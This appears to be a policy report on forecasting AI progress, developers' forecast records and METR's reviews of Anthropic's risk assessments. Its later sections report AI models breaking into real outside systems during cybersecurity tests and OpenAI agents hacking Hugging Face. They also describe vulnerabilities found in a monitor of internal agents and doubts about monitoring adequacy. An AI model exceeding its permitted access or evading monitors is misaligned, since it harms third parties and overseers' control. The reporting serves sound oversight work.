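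METR's older tasks also became too easy, and it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new, harder set and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour.

A full-time month is about 167 working hours, which is 6.2 times the current horizon of 27 hours, or 2.63 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, public models would reach a one-month horizon in about 9.5 months, around September 2027. At seven months per doubling, METR's 2025 estimate for the previous six years, they would reach it in about 18 months, in mid-2028.

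The forecast depends much more on the pace than on the starting point. If the true horizon in November 2026 was 20 hours instead of 27, the faster forecast moves back by about a month and a half, whereas choosing the wrong pace shifts it by nine months.

Past results give some reason to prefer the faster pace. A METR researcher noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The November measurement was already well above that, although METR made it on different tasks.

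Industry-wide trends can be misleading about a single company. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once on Epoch's index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. The companies may have made the same improvement at different times, so two accelerations at the frontier don't necessarily mean a third is coming. A regulator forecasting a company's next model should probably start with that company's own record.

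Statistics cannot fully settle which curve to use. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well they predicted later models, mainly over six months. On the three measures that accelerated, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall, but several accelerating curves also did well on each measure. Curves that agree over six months can differ greatly over two years, and a new law can easily take that long.

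### What outsiders can see and what only developers know

Outsiders know more about hardware than about any other part of AI development. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Outsiders can use such figures to estimate how large anyone's training runs could be, but not to find out what a company did with its chips.

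| Input to a forecast | What outsiders can see | What developers usually keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip sales, data centres, power demand | How many chips worked on each model, for how long and at what precision |
| Training methods | Published research and open models | Training data and unpublished efficiency gains |
| Pretraining loss | Whatever a company chooses to publish | Full loss curves and forecasts from small runs |
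| Reinforcement learning | Better scores after release | How much compute it used and how fast the model was still improving |
| Abilities | Tests of released models | Tests of internal models and early versions |
| Plans | Announcements | Dates and sizes of future runs |

A cooperative developer can quite suddenly publish data it had kept private, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their losses. Anthropic's curve included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Until Anthropic published the curve, anyone extrapolating from released models was working with old data.

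Other evidence stays private even after an outsider has examined it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used inside access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is probably one of the most important inputs to a forecast of the company's next models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it.

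## The record of past forecasts by developers and outsiders

Anthropic's researchers have much better evidence than outsiders about how much AI speeds up their work, and even they are unsure how to interpret it. Companies with this kind of evidence have a mixed public record of forecasting. They have accurately predicted abilities of models they were about to release, but have tended to expect broader changes too early. Independent forecasters have mostly expected advances too late, sometimes by years.

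The table below lists ten public forecasts by developers or their leaders. Anthropic sent the forecast about "powerful AI" to the White House science office, which had asked for advice on national AI policy (Anthropic, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the target of an AI research intern in a livestream quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

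| Date | Forecaster and audience | Wording | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, to a US Senate subcommittee | In two to three years, a "substantial risk" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" for large biological attacks | July 2025 to July 2026 | Hard to judge, because he forecast a risk |
| March 2024 | Elon Musk of xAI, to the public | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Failed on any ordinary reading, though he named no test |
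| January 2025 | Altman, to the public | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Too vague to judge |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | About March 2027 | Still open, partly met |
| March 2025 | Amodei, at a public event | AI writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and perhaps "essentially all" in twelve | September 2025 and March 2026 | Apparently missed both |
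| June 2025 | OpenAI, to the public | Upcoming models "will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology" | None | Met in July 2025, by OpenAI's own precautionary judgement |
| October 2025 | Altman, to the public | "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, to the public | Planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" in cybersecurity | None | Met in February 2026, again as a precaution |
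| May 2026 | Clark, to the public | "by the end of 2028, it's more likely than not" that an AI fully trains its successor (60% or more) | End of 2028 | Still open |
| September 2026 | Amodei, to the public | AI agents "could" take over the internet with a botnet within 6 to 12 months | March to September 2027 | Still open |

Clark's forecast is the only one with a numerical probability. A forecast that uses "may", "could" or "plausible" is nearly impossible to get wrong. Altman also didn't say what would count as agents joining the workforce, so a reader could cite almost any office in 2025 as evidence for or against his remark.

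### Code and "powerful AI"

Amodei's forecast about code is the clearest miss among the numerical forecasts. In June 2026, nine months after the later of his two dates for AI writing 90% of code, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic would presumably have reported more than 90% if that were true. The share elsewhere was probably lower, because Anthropic is one of the heaviest users of AI coding tools.

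Amodei has disputed that he was wrong. In October 2025 he said that AI was already writing 90% of the code inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. The figure could depend on which code is counted, since programmers produce many drafts and throwaway scripts that never become part of a product, and AI probably writes a larger share of those. In March he hadn't specified how to measure the share.

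The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Fortune adds that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If AI wrote 85% of it, the remaining 15% would still be about 1.2 times the old total, so engineers could have been writing as much code themselves as before.

The forecast failed, but it was still useful. An official who took it literally would have prepared about a year too early, at least in Anthropic's case, while one who dismissed it as hype would have been badly surprised.

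Anthropic's forecast to the White House gave a fuller definition, describing systems that could match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use every interface available to a person doing digital work. The systems could also work independently for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots.

Models have met parts of this definition. They produce groundbreaking mathematics, and METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours in November. But a model with that horizon still fails at half the tasks of that length, so it falls short of working dependably alone for weeks. The forecast's deadline is about March 2027, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be closer to the definition than its public ones. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a model matches Nobel Prize winners in "most disciplines", so people may well still disagree about the outcome after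 the deadline.

Anthropic also made this forecast sound firmer than its source. Its submission to the government cites Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The submission, written five months later, omits the possibility of a long delay. Anthropic may have become more confident in that time, but a policymaker who read only the submission would not have known that the essay was less definite.

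### Forecasts that the developer grades

OpenAI's warnings about its "High" tier came true quickly. In biology, this tier means roughly that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI published its biology warning on 18 June 2025 and released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, 29 days later. It classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity eight weeks after its cybersecurity warning.

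In both cases, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had the dangerous ability and was classifying it as High as a precaution. The outcomes therefore show that OpenAI correctly anticipated its own decisions to add safeguards, but they are much weaker evidence that it can foresee what its models will be able to do. The warnings came only four to eight weeks ahead, so the company was probably already testing the models it was warning about. That much notice may be enough for a regulator to arrange a test, but not to hire staff or pass a law.

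Amodei's Senate testimony is harder to score. In May 2025, shortly before the period he named, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help novices make biological weapons. But in Anthropic's later Mythos trial, the participants with doctorates all produced seriously flawed plans. His forecast of a "substantial risk" is compatible with both results, and would also be compatible with a period in which nobody attempts an attack.

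On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built its research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the target, defined it, took its own measurements and graded the result. One of those measurements, 3.1 workdays, reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says it doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

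The claim is probably still true, because METR measured 27 hours on public models, which is more than three eight-hour working days. OpenAI has also been fairly open about the limits. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports on its researchers' use of agents and their output, and acknowledges that the agents' performance remains uneven.

OpenAI was trying to build the intern as well as predicting it. Altman called the intern and its planned successor, a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, the "core thrust of our research program". A company that puts its main research effort into meeting a target date has a good chance of meeting it, especially if it also decides what counts as meeting it. OpenAI may also have mixed feelings about its success. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,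 called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend.

### What Anthropic told government, the public and investors

Companies rarely describe the same future ability to several audiences in documents that outsiders can compare. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, it did so for AI's ability to do AI research and eventually build its own successors, often called recursive self-improvement.

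The White House received a date for powerful AI, as described above, while the public received both dates and numbers. Clark gave his forecast of 60% or more in May 2026. In June he and a colleague, Marina Favaro, published the figure of more than 80% of code. They also warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement and urged an industry-wide pause. Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and that the time had come for binding regulation.

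Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research. American companies must file this document before they first sell shares to the public. The passage, which Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, gives no percentage, although Anthropic had published one less than five months earlier. Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan notes that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

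Readers disagree about whether Anthropic's S-1 filing is alarming. It has 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls them the wildest in history. One warning is that models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company plays down the danger "quite a lot" and treats aligning AI as mostly an ordinary engineering matter. Both descriptions seem fair, since the filing is more frightening than other companies' prospectuses but milder than Anthropic's own essays.

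The larger difference is in how Anthropic presents the ability. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, is the core of the company's business plan and that it would lose to its rivals without it. In June, Anthropic had told the public that the same development was a reason for a pause. These positions are consistent if Anthropic wants every company to slow down together and intends to race until they do. But a regulator who read only the essays would underestimate how much the company depends on achieving recursive self-improvement. Investors relying on the filing alone might also underestimate how soon Anthropic's leaders expect it.

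Some of the best forecasting evidence in the filing is financial. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Some of the agreements require minimum payments even if demand is low. A company would not sign them unless it expected very large demand, so an official can learn more about its real expectations from these agreements than from a warning that something "could" happen. Anthropic also admits that it previously underestimated how much compute it would need, an error in the opposite direction from Amodei's about code.

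### Different audiences, different liability

Much of the difference in tone probably comes from the law. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The safe harbour that normally protects listed companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

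Forecasts in a prospectus still have some protection. Courts generally consider specific warnings printed alongside a forecast. An honest opinion is not false merely because events prove it wrong, but it can be misleading if the company hides facts that undercut it. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to describe every danger at length and predict as little as possible, and Anthropic's filing comes very close to doing that.

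A lot of money depends on that advice. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Section 11 caps damages at the price investors paid in the offering, so the theoretical maximum is roughly that amount, though actual awards are usually far smaller. California's maximum penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million per violation.

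Liability for the filing does not mean that anyone checked it in advance. Anthropic had to state on the cover that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator had judged its accuracy. If the filing is misleading, lawyers for shareholders who have lost money are the most likely to find out.

Before the filing, the website The State of AI described Anthropic's dilemma. If the company wrote about the danger as bluntly as its own staff do, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a document conceding that its main product might be catastrophic, but a senior safety researcher's public statements would contradict anything milder. Anthropic seems to have resolved this by describing the danger without giving numbers.

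Securities law also restricts what a company may say while it prepares an offering. In June, Anthropic announced its confidential draft in a short notice that contained little more than a statement that the number of shares and the price were undecided. The restrictions evidently did not prevent its leaders from publishing long essays on the dangers of AI.

The law is much less strict about forecasts made to government. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime, but prosecutors would have to show that the company did not believe its forecast when it made it. Anthropic's submission on powerful AI was voluntary advice, and the company has no duty to correct it if its expectations change. A public talk or blog post carries even less legal risk, unless it deceives customers or investors.

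Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its leaders' remarks can move the share price, and shareholders can sue if those remarks are fraudulent. They would normally have to prove that the speaker knew the remark was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and the safe harbour now covers many of the company's forecasts. Even so, its public forecasts may become vaguer as lawyers review them before publication.

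Investors had the strongest legal protection of the three audiences, but on this subject they got vaguer statements than the public did. Strict liability makes a company careful about facts, but it also discourages predictions with specific dates, which are what a regulator most needs. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors. If courts treated that document as strictly as the existing one, it would probably add many warnings but few predictions with specific dates.

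### What independent forecasters expected

The best outside record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run several large studies of AI. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Over several months, the participants gave probabilities for events between 2024 and 2100, argued in teams, and revised their answers.

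In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. On four measures of AI progress (three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad), superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%, which give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. AI won gold after three years, whereas the median forecast was 13 years among superforecasters and eight among experts.

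Across all the questions that had fallen due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and they overestimated progress in some areas, such as certain climate technologies. Their large misses on AI were mostly underestimates and did not reflect general incompetence. Participants answered before ChatGPT appeared, when much less was publicly known about how fast language models were improving.

Forecasters in an earlier contest also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%.

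The institute's 2025 study of biological risk is the most relevant one for regulators because it connects an AI capability to the harm it might cause. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

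Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. But tests with SecureBio, which had helped create the exam, suggested that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, before the institute published the study. By the experts' reasoning, the annual risk could already have been five times as high as their starting estimate. They thought that combining stronger protections on AI models with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring it back to about 0.4%. An official who relied on both their risk estimate and their timeline would have planned to introduce these safeguards at least five years too late.

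Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its first published results came from 339 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. On average, they gave a 23% probability to a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which, among other things, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. That scenario resembles what Anthropic told the White House to expect by early 2027.

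| Forecasters | Question | Central forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Best AI score on competition mathematics, mid-2022 | About 13% | About 50% |
| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | Year AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2035 | 2025 |
| Experts in the same tournament | Same | 2030 | 2025 |
| 46 biology and biosecurity experts, 2025 study | Year AI matches top virologists on a troubleshooting test | After 2030 | Apparently April 2025 |
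| Expert panel, 339 members | Share of US working hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18%, up from about 4% in 2024 | Not yet due |
| Expert panel | Chance of the "rapid" scenario by the end of 2030 | 23% | Not yet due |

### How much the comparison can bear

The data are too thin to conclude that a regulator should use the midpoint between a developer's date and an outsider's date. Of the ten developer forecasts above, about five have a result. Two failed and three came true by the company's own judgement. Even if these five were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

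Developers' publicly known forecasts are far from a random sample. Developers choose what to predict in public and tend to draw attention to the forecasts that proved correct, while journalists and critics remember the embarrassing ones. The dates that companies give the EU's AI Office would be the most useful forecasts for this comparison, but they are confidential. The institute, by contrast, sets its questions in advance and can score all of them when they fall due.

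Developers and outsiders have also rarely forecast the same thing. Biology is one of the closest matches, and there OpenAI was more accurate. In the first half of 2025, it expected its upcoming models to reach its danger tier, while most of the outside experts expected AI to match virologists only after 2030. But troubleshooting a laboratory protocol on a test is different from helping a novice build a weapon, and OpenAI could probably examine an early version of the model it was warning about. The comparison supports asking developers about models they are already building, but it is little help in judging whose forecast for 2030 is better.

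The outsiders' forecasting errors on AI are less independent than they look. Someone who underestimates how fast language models are improving will be wrong about mathematics, reading comprehension and virology at once, so several bad forecasts may reflect a single mistake. Forecasters can learn from that mistake. Those who saw AI win a gold medal ten years before the superforecasters' median forecast have presumably adjusted, and they might even overcorrect.

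A developer can influence whether its own forecasts come true. OpenAI's success with the research intern therefore shows that it can meet a target, but is weaker evidence that it can foresee events it doesn't control. This distinction doesn't matter to a regulator that only wants to know when research agents will arrive, so a company's internal targets are still useful to that regulator.

The same influence can make a forecast fail. If governments adopted Amodei's proposed pauses between models and an AI first trained its successor in 2029, Clark's forecast would be wrong even if he had correctly judged how fast the technology could advance.

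## Outside reviews of developers' risk assessments

It can take years to learn whether a forecast was right, but outsiders can review a risk assessment as soon as a developer has written it. These reviews also partly check forecasts, because a company that calls its current models safe usually has some expectation of how long that will remain true.

Most of what the public knows about these reviews comes from the non-profit METR's work on Anthropic. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments at least five times, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic features most because it publishes more for outsiders to criticise. Its August 2026 report has 186 pages, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Most of the known faults in developers' risk assessments are therefore in Anthropic's, but this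 is not evidence that its assessments are worse than its rivals'.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) addressed the danger that a model could do research without people and so produce harmful advances faster than anyone could prepare for them. The company argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. The model had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

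METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, examines the survey closely. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The answers were short-range capability forecasts by people who knew the model well, which is roughly what a regulator would want.

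The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as fifteen who each put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one of the five never directly answered the question.

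METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could still bias the result downwards. The survey's wording may have done the same. According to its opening line, employees' answers would help to rule the next danger level in or out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with programmers.

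Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Better survey questions would not have closed this gap in Anthropic's argument. By November, METR had evidence of a large speed-up at Anthropic without full automation.

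METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original report alone.

A regulator judging an unreleased model would have only the survey, some internal data and the company's word, without months of public use as further evidence. Even for Opus 4.6, the outside assessment came late. METR officially began its review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April, but Anthropic's staff had been using the much stronger Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover, since 24 February.

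The review led Anthropic to make, or at least promise, corrections. METR expected the company to fix the miscounted answer and restore the word "modest", which the report had omitted when describing the software improvements in the survey question. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed these changes, so readers could see what the company had originally written.

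### Misalignment, and an incident nobody had noticed

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This is the risk that its models cause serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's report covered models as of 15 July, including Model 2, an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release.

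Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

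A "low" risk rating is much less reassuring than it sounds if the model is safe only because it is not very capable. Such a model stops being safe when it becomes capable enough, so a regulator who accepts the assessment needs to know roughly when that will happen. The assessment is therefore no more reliable than the capability forecast that accompanies it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can catch bad reasoning in it but will usually miss anything the company overlooked.

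On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this set contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6.

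METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had assessed the danger of sabotage by that same model in March. The break-in had already happened, but apparently nobody at either organisation knew about it. Preparing raw records for an outsider revealed the incident, which a close reading of the company's own account, even unredacted, had not. Anthropic then widened its search to some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

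### Whether July's models had crossed the threshold

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Because the threshold covers expected progress, the company's own forecast can be enough to trigger it.

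In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

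METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The public sentence in August was probably an honest best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered most because the estimate was so close to a threshold. An estimate slightly below two could reflect the clustering just under thresholds that economic theory predicts, or it could be an honest company's estimate that happened to fall there. A single case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a regulator who had seen both versions would at least have known to raise the question.

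### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR published a second, much larger piece of work on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

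The reviewers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. On that measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

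When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025.

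Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' output. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, and AI researchers mainly speed up improvements in methods. If better methods contributed a share *s* of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve (1 + *s*)/*s* times as fast for overall progress to double. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds.

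Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of the product of work and experimental compute. If compute stays the same, researchers must do four times as much work to double the pace and nine times as much to triple it. She guesses that the figure is now about ten, because easy ideas run out faster when everyone is working faster.

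Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. In April they reported a fourfold speed-up for Mythos, which by Cotra's arithmetic, with *s* at one half, would give 1.5 times the progress. That is consistent with the company's view that its overall pace had less than doubled. But both speed-up figures are employees' impressions of their own productivity, which METR had good reason to distrust in May. Lines of code are no more reliable as a measure, since Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold rise in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

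Outsiders who looked only at released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the internal models rules out that explanation. He adds that the result surprised many people, including METR's own staff, although Anthropic's leaders had been saying much the same for months. In this case, the developer's public warnings were more accurate than the outsiders' expectations.

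### What readers cannot see

Anthropic's control over the reviews changed during 2026, as the table shows.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The report, a private supplement and written answers | Could redact, and could veto the whole review | Nothing |
| 20 October, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Could redact, and could veto the whole review | Nothing |
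| 5 November, acceleration | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic never used its veto in these cases, and METR had said in May that it wanted to move away from general vetoes. In November METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. These terms were clearly better, but the public saw less of the important evidence than before because METR now had access to material that Anthropic had reason to keep confidential.

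According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is close to a forecast, and readers have to take it on trust because the details of bottlenecks are hidden.

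The forecasts matter even more for a regulator. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists "forecasts of a future model's metrics" among the data that Anthropic let it examine. So Anthropic makes the kind of internal forecasts a regulator would want, and METR has read at least some of them. The public has not seen them, and METR did not publish its own forecasts for future models.

Anthropic reasonably justifies the redactions by saying the material could speed up other developers. Evidence about which methods are working helps predict progress, and it helps competitors for the same reason. More goodwill from Anthropic would not remove this conflict. A government office with a duty of secrecy could read the material without passing it to rivals, though the material could then be stolen from that office too. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

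In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists have to trust only that the reviewers are not lying. Otherwise, nobody can tell a good reviewer from one that is too friendly to the company. She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims, since most are too vague to verify. She wants reviewers to investigate open questions and produce new evidence, which fairly describes the acceleration study. METR published that study six weeks after her essay, without most of its best evidence.

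### What the other developers have opened

Parts of Google DeepMind's account of its own progress are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

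A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The interview appears in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true if AI is keeping up a pace that would otherwise have slowed, or if the change came too recently to show up in the index. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about faster product releases, a subject on which a company has some reason to sound impressive. METR has published no study of Google like the one it did at Anthropic, so an outsider has little basis for choosing among these explanations.

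Google has allowed an outside review at least once. It worked with METR, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, on the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents go out of control inside the companies that build them. According to METR's description of the terms, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose. METR wrote that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company had redacted anything else important to the report's conclusions.

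OpenAI has since opened itself to outside review more than Google or Meta have. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model before release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities and that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live systems. METR has not verified OpenAI's claim. METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

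These were useful checks on particular systems and events, but none was a public review of a regular risk assessment or an estimate of how fast OpenAI's research is speeding up. OpenAI publishes its own account of that speedup, as it did with its automated research intern. METR also names Amazon, but not Elon Musk's xAI, among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments.

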